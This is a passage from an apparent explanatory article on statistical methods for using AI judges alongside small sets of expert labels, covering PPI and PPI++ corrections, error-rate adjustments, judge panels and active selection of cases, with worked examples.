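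All these benchmarks test general abilities such as chat, mathematics and coding, so the result may not carry over to medicine or law. It would carry over only if cases that look alike deserved the same verdict. In the warfarin example, two questions about ibuprofen for back pain may differ by one word in the patient's list of medicines, and that word reverses the right answer, so a search for similar cases could easily give the model the wrong precedent. The experts' set would also have to contain useful precedents for each specialty, and the experts would have to agree with one another, since a single eccentric verdict could influence many machine labels. The developer would also need a large pool of unlabelled cases, which confidentiality often rules out.

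### What 160 examples can and can't show

Another recent result seems to show that a judge can be trained with very little effort. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer a question and then predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answer from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Base could already predict the scores fairly well from a few examples in its prompt. Training then alternated between two phases. One used reinforcement learning to reward good answers and accurate predictions. The other replaced the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trained only on those numbers. On one test set, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to the average error falling from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. A comparison method that used about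 5,000 examples reached 0.68.

The training used only 160 examples, but each was a question that needed many labels. The model went through the questions 15 times and wrote new answers each time, so GPT-5.4 must have scored at least 2,400 answers. An expert who took five minutes over each answer would need at least 200 hours.

The study also did not measure agreement with experts, because every score came from a language model, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The improvement held up when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring, which shows that the small model had not just learned GPT-5.4's quirks. But models can share preferences that experts don't. In the Rwandan study, for example, the model judges agreed with one another much more than with the doctors.

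Only expert labels can establish how closely a student model agrees with experts, even when it agrees closely with its teacher. If a teacher matches experts on 80% of pass-or-fail verdicts and a student matches the teacher on 95%, the student could match the experts on anywhere from 75% to 85%.

The right safeguard when training on machine-made labels is to test only on expert ones. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did this for a different task in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, which predicts the outcomes of claims in UK employment tribunals. They trained their models on 32,030 labels that a language model had extracted from the tribunals' decisions, and tested them only on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labelled.

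### Inherited blind spots

The main objection to machine-made labels is that a judge model will learn its teacher's mistakes. For example, GPT-4o gave high marks for legal provisions to the Polish judgment that cited nonexistent articles. A legal judge model trained on such scores would learn to accept invented citations.

MedVAL's results suggest that a teacher model limits how well its students perform, though not strictly. None of the four smaller models reached the F1 of 0.545 that GPT-4o scored on the four levels before fine-tuning, but GPT-4o mini came within 0.005 of it. GPT-4o improved to 0.587 after training on its own filtered grades, so the filter must have removed some of its mistakes.

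The filter can remove a mistake only if GPT-4o is inconsistent between writing an answer and grading it. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy. It may put this claim in an answer that is supposed to contain only trivial errors, and then grade the answer as low risk. The grade matches the intended label, so the filter keeps the example. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in judges that score systems from their own model family, since both may be missing the information needed to spot an error.

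A checker from another model family would catch some of these cases but not all, since judges from several developers made the same mistakes on the Polish medical exams. The filter also discards examples in which GPT-4o failed to detect a serious error it had inserted. These are probably among the examples the new judge most needs to be trained on.

Expert test labels are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on the teacher. In one of MedVAL's test cases, a radiologist found no sign of pneumonia, but the AI-written summary said "Suggestive of pneumonia". The physician rated the summary level 4. GPT-4o rated it level 2 before training and level 4 afterward.

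But an expert test can reveal only the kinds of error it contains. MedVAL's test texts came from the same error instructions as its training data, so a judge could do well by learning to recognize GPT-4o's deliberate errors. Aali and colleagues reply that the texts also contained unplanned errors, and that the judges improved on tasks they had not trained on. But those tasks used the same error instructions, and Qwen3-4B got worse on one of them, summarizing doctor-patient conversations. On MEDEC, a separate test of finding errors in medical text, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%. This is better evidence that the skill transfers, but the gains are modest.

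### Errors that pass both checks

A mistake will get past both the filter and the experts if the teacher doesn't recognize it and the test set doesn't include it. Rare mistakes are the most likely to be missed, because a test set may contain few or no examples of them.

The experts may also share the teacher's mistake. If a guideline changed recently and the labels from both GPT-4o and the physicians still follow the old version, the judge will approve outdated advice and still seem to agree perfectly with the experts.

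Finally, some errors can go undetected because MedVAL tests whether a text is faithful to its source. If a doctor's note gives the wrong dose and the summary copies it, the summary is faithful, so GPT-4o, the filter and a physician following the instructions could all give it level 1. To find such errors, physicians would have to compare some of the ordinary texts that the judge passes with the patient's full record.

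## How can a small expert sample correct a judge's errors?

A judge will make some errors no matter how it is trained. A small set of expert labels can correct for these errors in averages, such as the share of a system's answers that experts would pass, without changing the judge. The labels can show that the judge passes 12 too many answers in every hundred, but not which ones, so they don't make any single verdict more reliable.

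### The basic correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs two random samples of a system's answers. The judge scores both samples, and experts score only the smaller one. This gives three pass rates:

- A, the judge's pass rate on the n answers that only the judge scored
- B, the judge's pass rate on the m answers that experts also scored
- E, the experts' pass rate on those m answers

The estimate subtracts the judge's measured bias from its pass rate:

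PPI estimate = A − (B − E)

Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, so A is 80%. On 100 other answers, the verdicts are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Experts fail | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The judge passes 82% of these and the experts 70%, so the judge is 12 points too lenient. The corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

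To find the margin of error, let j be the judge's verdict on an answer and e the experts' verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The variance of the estimate is

Var(j) / n + Var(j − e) / m

The first term is 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000, or 0.00016. In the second term, j − e is 1 on the 15 false passes, −1 on the 3 false fails and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 0.12 and its mean square is 0.18, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.1656. Dividing by 100 gives 0.00166. The two terms add up to 0.00182, and the square root gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points.

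The 100 expert labels alone would give a pass rate of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points. The developer would need about 116 expert labels to reach a standard error of 4.3 points without the judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) calls this number the effective sample size. In this example, 1,000 judge verdicts save only 16 expert labels, but those labels would cost about $6,200 at the $388 per record that the *CancerGUIDE* team paid.

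Plain PPI can also make an estimate worse. If the judge had disagreed with the experts on 24 of the 100 answers, 12 in each direction, Var(j − e) would be 0.24. That is more than the variance of the experts' verdicts, 0.21, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

### Giving the judge less weight

PPI++ avoids this problem by adding a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge's verdicts count:

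PPI++ estimate = E + λ(A − B)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' pass rate alone. The weight with the smallest variance is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × Cov(e, j) / Var(j)

In the example, the covariance is 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.096 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, so λ is about 0.59. The estimate becomes 70 + 0.59 × (80 − 82), or 68.8%. Its standard error is 3.9 points, about the same as 137 labels would give without the judge, though only 100 were used.

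The lower weight reflects how well this judge's verdicts predict the experts'. Experts passed 67 of the 82 answers that the judge passed (82%) and 3 of the 18 that it failed (17%), a gap of 65 percentage points. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 100 points. Multiplying 0.65 by 1,000/1,100, to allow for the limited number of judge verdicts, gives a weight of 0.59.

The same reasoning applies to scores on a scale. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, replace each judge score with the average expert score for answers that received it, then correct any remaining average error. Fitting this map from judge scores to expert scores is called calibration, and it helps most when the relationship between them isn't linear. For example, if answers that the judge rates 1, 2 and 3 get average expert scores of 1, 2 and 9, no single weight fits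 the pattern. In simulations of such cases, fitting a separate value for each judge score gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have a different method for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passes, and its specificity, the share of the experts' fails that it also fails:

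corrected rate = (A + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 67/70, or 0.957, and specificity is 15/30, or 0.50. The corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.457, about 65.6%. Its standard error is nearly 8 points, much larger than the 4.6 points from the expert labels alone.

The estimate is so imprecise partly because dividing by 0.457 more than doubles any error in the numerator. The formula also wastes information because it uses the 100 expert labels only to measure the judge and leaves out the experts' 70% pass rate on those answers.

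Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that plain PPI has a lower variance than this formula in large samples unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as plain PPI, and for pass-or-fail verdicts no other standard large-sample method beats it. A maximum-likelihood method, which estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, does as well as PPI++. The higher variance therefore comes from the simple formula rather than from using error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses these error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate, and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

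The ranking of the methods held up on real data. Chen, Lu and colleagues took people's votes on three pairs of chatbots, kept a random 10% as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.76 to 0.96 |

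A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the last method gave almost no information. For some pairs, the intervals from uncorrected judge scores did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits.

But the test does not show that the judges were worth using. Each split had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were not much better than guessing on some pairs, and the best correction could not recover information missing from their verdicts.

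Developers can also use a judge's error rates to decide whether a system meets a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the system's true failure rate into a limit on the judge's failure rate. Suppose a developer has to show that fewer than 40% of a system's answers are bad, and the judge fails 50% of bad answers and 4.3% of good ones. If the system were exactly at the limit, the judge would fail 0.043 + (0.50 − 0.043) × 0.40 = 22.6% of its answers. The method then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the two error rates. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system, the threshold falls to about 15.8%.

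The judge marked 20% of the 1,000 answers as failures, so the system does not qualify. The 100 expert labels alone would have qualified it, because 30 failures out of 100 is significantly below 40%. Feng, Shen and colleagues work out which combinations of error rates make their test stronger than expert labels alone and which make it weaker. They accept that PPI is often more powerful but prefer their method because it shows the judge's error rates. A developer can get both advantages by estimating with PPI++ and reporting the error rates alongside the estimate.

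### How much can a judge save?

With PPI++, the saving depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ² × n / (n + m))

In the example, ρ is 0.55 and ρ² is 0.30. If the judge scored a million answers instead of 1,000, the effective sample size would rise only from 137 to 142. Beyond about ten judge verdicts per expert label, only a better judge makes much difference.

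In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. With unlimited judge verdicts, judges at these two thresholds would multiply the effective number of expert labels by 1.67 and 1.25. When a judge and the experts pass the same share of answers, ρ equals Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0.5 would therefore give a multiplier of at most 1.33, and the median kappa of 0.78 in Li and colleagues' healthcare review would give at most about 2.6.

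Merad and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data. When the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.9 with the expert labels, combining 500 expert labels with 1,000 judge verdicts gave an estimate about as precise as 1,100 expert labels alone. They also used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was a security risk. A frontier model used as the judge overstated the share of risky conversations by 13 points, and its correlation with the experts was 0.59. By the formula, combining 100 expert labels with the judge's verdicts on the other 468 conversations would be about as precise as using 140 expert labels alone.

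If a judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved this limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, as summarized by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the formula above leads to the same limit. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the judge works out its own answer and passes any reply that matches. Its verdict is then correct exactly when its own answer is correct. If the judge is no more accurate than the system, it gives at least as many wrong verdicts as the system gives wrong answers.

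Suppose a system gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and the judge is no more accurate, so it makes at least 10 wrong verdicts. The most useful judge with 10 errors catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 correct ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it multiplies the effective number of expert labels by 1.8. In general, if θ is the system's true pass rate, the highest possible ρ² is 1 − 1/(2θ) and the highest possible multiplier is 2θ, which is never more than 2. PPI++ is already as efficient as a large-sample method can be with such verdicts, so a better correction method can't exceed this limit.

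This argument assumes that the expert labels come from a random sample and that the judge is better than chance. A judge that was almost always wrong would be very informative, because the developer could reverse its verdicts. The limit is also a best case, and the multiplier would be about 1.25 if the judge's 10 errors were 5 missed failures and 5 false alarms.

A more accurate judge can exceed the limit. One that misses two failures and raises two false alarms per 100 answers would multiply the effective number of expert labels by 2.5. In specialist work, a judge may also be better at checking answers than at producing them, especially if it has a physician's rubric or a reference answer. The limit matters most when an older model judges a newer, stronger one without either of these aids.

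But a judge that is more accurate than the system does not guarantee a large saving. In the worked example, the judge made 18 errors while the system gave 30 bad answers, so the limit did not apply, yet the judge's multiplier was only 1.4.

### Samples that are not random

PPI assumes that the judge's average error on the labelled answers is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest. Suppose a judge is 20 points too lenient on cancer questions and 5 points too lenient on all others. If 10% of the system's questions are about cancer, the overall bias is 6.5 points. If half of the labels are about cancer because oncologists were the easiest experts to recruit, the measured bias is 12.5 points, and the corrected pass rate will be 6 points too low.

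The developer can fix this by applying the correction separately to each specialty and weighting the results by each specialty's share of the work. Merad and colleagues include this stratified method in the free software library GLIDE. The method needs enough labels in every specialty, which are difficult to get when most specialties have only a handful of doctors. A developer can also deliberately choose some cases more often than others, provided the chance of choosing each case is known.

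Even when labels are sampled at random, several from the same patient case, as in the PrecepTron test, contain less information than the same number from different cases. GLIDE has a version for such groups that calculates uncertainty from the group averages.

### Comparing two systems

Correcting a comparison is riskier than correcting one pass rate, because the judge may make different errors on each system. Suppose two systems each give good answers 70% of the time. The judge passes 50% of the first system's bad answers, as in the worked example, and 60% of the second system's, because those answers are more fluent. The judge then passes 82% of the first system's answers overall and 85% of the second's.

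A developer who has expert labels only for the first system might use the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that system to correct both results. The first corrected result would be right, at 70%, but the second would be 76.6%. The correction would increase a false lead of 3 points to 6.6 points, because it divides the error by 0.457.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that this happens with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true accuracy of both was known. The table gives the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

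| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates from one system applied to both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error rates measured for each system | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ with labels for each system | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

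Applying one system's error rates to the other was worse than no correction in both subjects, and in biology it made the better model look 33 points worse. PPI++ did best in mathematics and correctly identified the better model in biology, but its biology interval did not include the true lead. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, PPI++ estimated a biology lead of 13.7 points, which was nearly as far off, but the interval (4.2 to 22.4) just included the true lead.

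Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each system before trusting a comparison. This figure is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, the gap between Gemma (0.09) and Qwen (0.38) was a clear warning. In mathematics, the figures were 0.40 and 0.52, which did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still produced a wrong result with high confidence. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels between systems. Experts need to score answers from both, which doubles their work.

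### Very small samples

The PPI estimate is unbiased with any number of labels, but the confidence interval around it can be far too narrow when there are few. If a judge disagrees with experts on 5% of answers, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no disagreements. The variance formula then gives the same result as it would for a perfect judge.

PPI++ also requires the developer to estimate the weight λ from the same few expert labels, so a chance pattern in them can produce a poor estimate. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reduces this risk by pulling the estimate toward a more stable value. It reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 expert labels, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on simulations.

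Merad and colleagues are more cautious, recommending standard intervals only with about 50 labels or more. Below that, they suggest the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The two recommendations concern somewhat different methods, so they may not directly contradict each other, but a developer with 30 labels can't treat either interval as exact. With 15 to 50 labels, it is safer to report the experts' own pass rate beside the corrected one and to avoid claims that depend on a few percentage points.

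Arawjo found that running ordinary significance tests on a judge's uncorrected scores produces too many false findings, even when the judge has a high agreement figure. For many agreement measures used with numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge with a small bias gives narrow intervals around a slightly wrong value. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, researchers combined several judges, kept separate validation data and had two people score a random subset. The judge reached "substantial agreement" with them but still produced a highly significant result that was false.

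### Do more judges help?

Combining several judges is a common way to reduce errors before correcting them. It works well if the judges make different mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli measured r for nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

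The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related tests, the panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%, below the best judge's 84.2% and 91.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their votes in other standard ways made little difference. Unanimous verdicts in the first test were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

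These comparisons slightly overstate how well the best single judge did, because Kohli identified it on the same items. The tasks were also far from medicine or law. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of ten models was clearly better than single models at finding facts in clinical summaries. Errors in that task may be mostly slips that differ between models, and a majority vote can remove those. A vote can't remove errors caused by a gap in knowledge that all the judges share, as when all seven judges in the Polish exam study passed the same wrong answers. PPI can correct the average for such errors, because it compares the panel with experts, but the developer still won't know which of the unlabelled answers are wrong.

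*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping all the judges, instead of only the most accurate ones as is usual, and using expert labels to learn how each judge's verdicts relate to the correct answer. This is right in theory, because an extra judge could never make the combined prediction worse if the developer knew exactly how the judges' verdicts related to the truth. Even a judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts.

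Li's experiments seem to support this strongly. On four public benchmarks, the full panel generally gave better probabilities than the top three, five or ten judges. On one benchmark, the log loss (an error measure) was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five.

However, another of Li's results makes these figures hard to trust. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. Calibration adjusts the prediction's confidence using only the share of judges voting for each answer, which isn't enough information to correct every wrong vote. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer has the same label in nearly every pair, so calibration can learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' votes. If so, the experiments don't show that weak judges help, and someone would need to repeat them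 with the order of the answers shuffled.

### Dividing the labels

Even when every judge provides useful information, a developer needs expert labels to learn how to combine their verdicts. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares two approaches for panels of up to seven judges: simple combination methods and a full table, which makes a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 combinations, so with 100 expert labels, many combinations would have one label or none.

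Simple methods, such as an average or a weighted sum, had lower error than the full table in 16 of 20 comparisons across four benchmarks, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The full table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a complicated pattern across six judges. Its squared error on that data fell from 0.224 to 0.061 with enough labels. The real benchmarks showed little sign of such patterns, so a weighted sum is a sensible starting point for a small project, although none of the benchmarks used specialist experts.

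A developer building a panel uses expert labels to rank the judges, fit the method that combines them, and choose between the resulting panels. Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between these steps, so 120 labels would give 30 for ranking, 60 for fitting and 30 for choosing. A developer comparing many panels needs more labels for the last step, because with only 30 the best-scoring panel may have come out ahead by chance.

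As with any trained judge, the developer then needs other labels to test the panel or correct its results.

For a single evaluation, a panel has to be much better than one judge to justify the expert labels used to build it. Suppose a developer has 200 expert labels, unlimited judge verdicts and a ready-made judge whose correlation with experts is 0.55. Using all 200 labels for PPI++ gives an effective sample size of about 287. If the developer instead uses 100 labels to build a panel with a correlation of 0.70, the remaining 100 give an effective sample size of only 196. The panel would need a correlation of about 0.81 to match the single judge's result.

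Using 100 labels to build the panel is easier to justify if the developer will use the panel again, since it only has to be built once. Each new system still needs its own expert labels for the correction, but a better panel gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

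## Which cases should the experts score?

The corrections in the last section work best when experts score a random sample. Random choice is safe, but it spends many labels on answers that the judge already scores correctly. Active sampling means choosing the items that experts label by their expected usefulness, which depends on what the labels are for:

| Purpose of the labels | Cases to send to experts |
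|---|---|
| Improve a judge | Cases likely to change how it scores, spread across topics |
| Measure a judge's agreement with experts | A sample that resembles the whole set |
| Estimate a system's quality | More of the cases that the judge probably gets wrong, with a known chance of choosing every case |
| Catch errors in daily use | Cases the judge is unsure about, plus a random share of the rest |

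Labels chosen for one purpose can mislead a developer who uses them for another. Labels on the answers that most confuse a judge may be good training data, but the judge will agree with the experts less often on those answers than on ordinary ones.

### Cases that improve a judge

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys the standard ways to choose training cases. Uncertainty sampling picks the cases a model is least sure about, so an answer that a judge gives a 55% chance of passing comes before one it gives 98%. A developer with several judges can similarly pick answers on which they disagree, such as those that split them three to two. Diversity sampling picks cases unlike those the experts have already labelled. After ten questions about ibuprofen, it would choose one about insulin. Hybrid methods combine uncertainty and diversity sampling.

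Each method can waste labels. A judge's score may be uncertain because the judge was trained on too few similar answers, in which case a label helps, or because experts themselves would disagree, in which case one more label adds little. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) therefore uses a model that produces a range of plausible scores for each answer, and selects answers by the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Selecting cases where judges disagree misses mistakes that all the judges make. Diversity sampling can use expensive labels on unusual cases that will rarely recur.

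The closest tests are on reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used a public set of people's choices between chatbot replies, acquired labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design, which spreads the comparisons to estimate the model's parameters precisely, did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A method that combined the two criteria did best throughout. A project that can collect only one or two batches of labels should therefore be wary of relying on uncertainty alone.

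Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also recommend a mixture. They look for pairs of answers that differ from those already labelled and whose predicted scores differ moderately. If one answer is obviously better, the expert's choice adds little information, and if the two are nearly identical, the choice is close to random. Labelling was also more efficient when the pairs included answers to different questions, though a physician may find it strange to compare a reply about asthma with one about warfarin.

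The gains from active selection may disappear when people provide the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks. Its main experiments used artificial labels that always favoured the better option, and on most tasks its active method matched or beat the other algorithms. When a crowd of people provided the labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The method assumes a single annotator, so disagreement within the crowd may explain the result. A panel of specialists who often disagree would pose the same problem.

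None of these tests used specialist experts. Two studies of specialist work are more encouraging, but they chose prompt examples for tasks other than judging. *ALLabel* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extracted materials, solvents, temperatures and similar details from chemistry and materials science texts. The first fifth of the labels went to texts that differed from one another, the next three fifths to texts that resembled many others, and the last fifth to texts like those the earlier examples covered worst. Labelling 5% to 10% of each collection, or roughly 25 to 70 texts, worked about as well as labelling all of it. A solvent's name is much less open to dispute than the quality of medical advice, so a judge would probably need more labels.

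*Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (Pourhabib, 2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. An expert has to write the correct query for each example. Pourhabib's method estimates how much each example would reveal, gives less weight to examples with unreliable labels, and takes at most one example per topic in each batch. It beat random selection with the same number of labels on both collections tested.

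Almost all of the gain came from limiting the selection to one example per topic. Choosing at random within each topic did as well as the full method, and the weighting for unreliable labels made no measurable difference. Picking the example farthest from those already labelled helped a little when there were few labels. Without the limit, the method used most of its labels on the largest topic, which supplied 350 of the 477 examples in one collection.

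For a judge, the equivalent is to group the answers by specialty or question type and have experts score one random answer from each group in every round. This takes little effort and is hard to get badly wrong, so it is a sensible default until someone tests the more elaborate methods on judges with expert labels.

### A sample that resembles the whole

In *Metric Match*, Unell and colleagues choose labels to find out how closely a judge agrees with people. A small random sample may happen to contain unusually easy or hard items, and their method uses other judges to detect such samples before anyone pays for labels:

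1. The judge under test and several other models score every item.
2. The developer calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models across the whole set.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can label.
4. The developer keeps the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole set.
5. Experts label that subset, and the developer reports the judge's agreement with them.

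Suppose the judge has a correlation of 0.70 with the other models on 300 summaries. On three random subsets of 20 summaries, the correlations are 0.52, 0.71 and 0.86. The experts would label the second subset because its correlation is closest to 0.70.

Unell and colleagues tested this with five judge models and 15 sets of human ratings of items including news summaries, stories and medical texts. Experts or other raters labelled between 5 and 50 items per test. The estimates had 18.7% less error on average than those from random samples, and reaching the same accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. The $1,041.67 saving mentioned earlier is the best case. On medical texts from the MedVAL project, 25 labels on chosen items estimated one agreement measure as accurately as 50 labels on random items.

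These are averages over many repetitions, while a developer chooses a sample once. *Metric Match* beat a random sample in only 53.8% of trials. By the paper's formula, the chosen subset was on average about the 10th best of the 20, barely better than a random pick. The average error probably fell by more than this rank suggests because the method avoids some of the worst samples. The advantage also shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 50 labels, the method lost slightly more often than it won on two of the four agreement measures.

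The method accepts some bias to get a less variable estimate. Suppose a judge's true correlation with experts is 0.70. Estimates from random samples of 20 might average 0.70 but typically miss by 0.12. A biased method's estimates might average 0.67 but vary by only 0.08 around that average, so they would typically miss the true value by about 0.085. The biased method is the better choice for a single decision. But averaging its results over many projects would not remove the bias, and the usual confidence intervals do not apply to it. A developer who must publish an agreement figure with a margin of error should still use a random sample.

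*Metric Match* also assumes that a subset representative of the agreement between models is representative of the agreement between the judge and people. This can fail when the judge is poor. On one rating of medical research summaries, the judges' agreement with people was about zero, and *Metric Match* had the lower average error in only 10% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the measure. The method is therefore least reliable for poor judges, which developers most need to detect, so it is better suited to re-checking a judge with a good record than to testing one for the first time.

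Unell and colleagues also tried a random sample with a correction. This method starts with the agreement between models on the whole set, then adds the difference between human and model agreement on the sample. *Metric Match* estimated agreement more accurately, but won only 39% of comparisons on whether a judge cleared a required level of agreement.

### Weighting the hard cases

Active sampling can also make an estimate of a system's quality more precise. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each answer its own chance of going to an expert. The estimated pass rate is the average, over all answers, of

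judge's verdict + (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) / chance of selection

where a pass is 1, a fail is 0, and the second part counts only if an expert scored the answer. If every answer has the same chance, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference.

An example with four answers shows why the division matters. The judge passes all four but has low confidence in its verdict on the last, so that answer always goes to an expert. Each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of being sent to one, so experts score two answers on average.

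| Answer | Judge | Expert | Chance of selection | Value if an expert scores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 (judge unsure) | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1 + (0 − 1)/1 = 0 |

The true pass rate is 75%. If the expert scores answers 1 and 4, the judge is wrong on half. A developer who assumed that this sample was typical would subtract 50 points from the judge's 100% pass rate and report 50%. If the expert had scored only the hard answer, the same calculation would give 0%. The weighted formula gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 75%, whichever answers the expert scores.

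Now suppose the judge is confident about answer 1 but wrong, so the true pass rate is 50%. Two times in three, no expert scores answer 1, and the estimate is 75%. The other third of the time, an expert does score it, so it counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/(1/3) = −2, and the estimate is 0%. The average over many repetitions is 50%, so the method is still unbiased, but any one estimate is far off.

Such jumps largely cancel out over thousands of answers, as long as no answer has a tiny chance of being selected. If answer 1 had a 1 in 100 chance, it would count as −99 whenever an expert scored it. If its chance were zero, no expert would see the error and no weight could correct for it. Experts therefore have to score some of the answers that look easy.

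### How much the weighting saves

According to Zrnic and Candès, the best chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of answer. The gain depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. Take the judge from the last section, which was wrong on 18% of answers, and suppose it has scored 1,000 answers and experts can score 100. If the developer knew the error rates in advance, the formula would give these results:

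| Where the judge's 180 errors are | Labels spent on confident answers | Equivalent number of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 among 200 unsure answers, 80 among 800 confident ones | 64 | 116 |
| 160 among 320 unsure answers, 20 among 680 confident ones | 34 | 153 |

In the first case, the best plan still assigns most labels to answers on which the judge is confident, because there are four times as many of them and they contain nearly half the errors. The labels are worth only 16% more than random ones. The gain is much larger in the second case, where the judge's confidence better predicts its mistakes. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly found in experiments that the benefit of choosing which items get the expensive rating depended on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors were spread, as well as on its overall error and how much the expensive ratings varied.

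Zrnic and Candès report that in tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method needed over 80% fewer labels than one that uses no model predictions. Part of that saving therefore comes from the predictions rather than from the choice of cases.

Poor estimates of uncertainty can make active sampling worse than random sampling. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval from a survey, using a prediction model deliberately trained on little data. Sampling where the model's uncertainty was high gave noisier results than sampling at random. Their solution estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and makes the selection probabilities more equal when the scores are poor. With enough data and a reasonable estimate of the errors, the result is no worse than random sampling.

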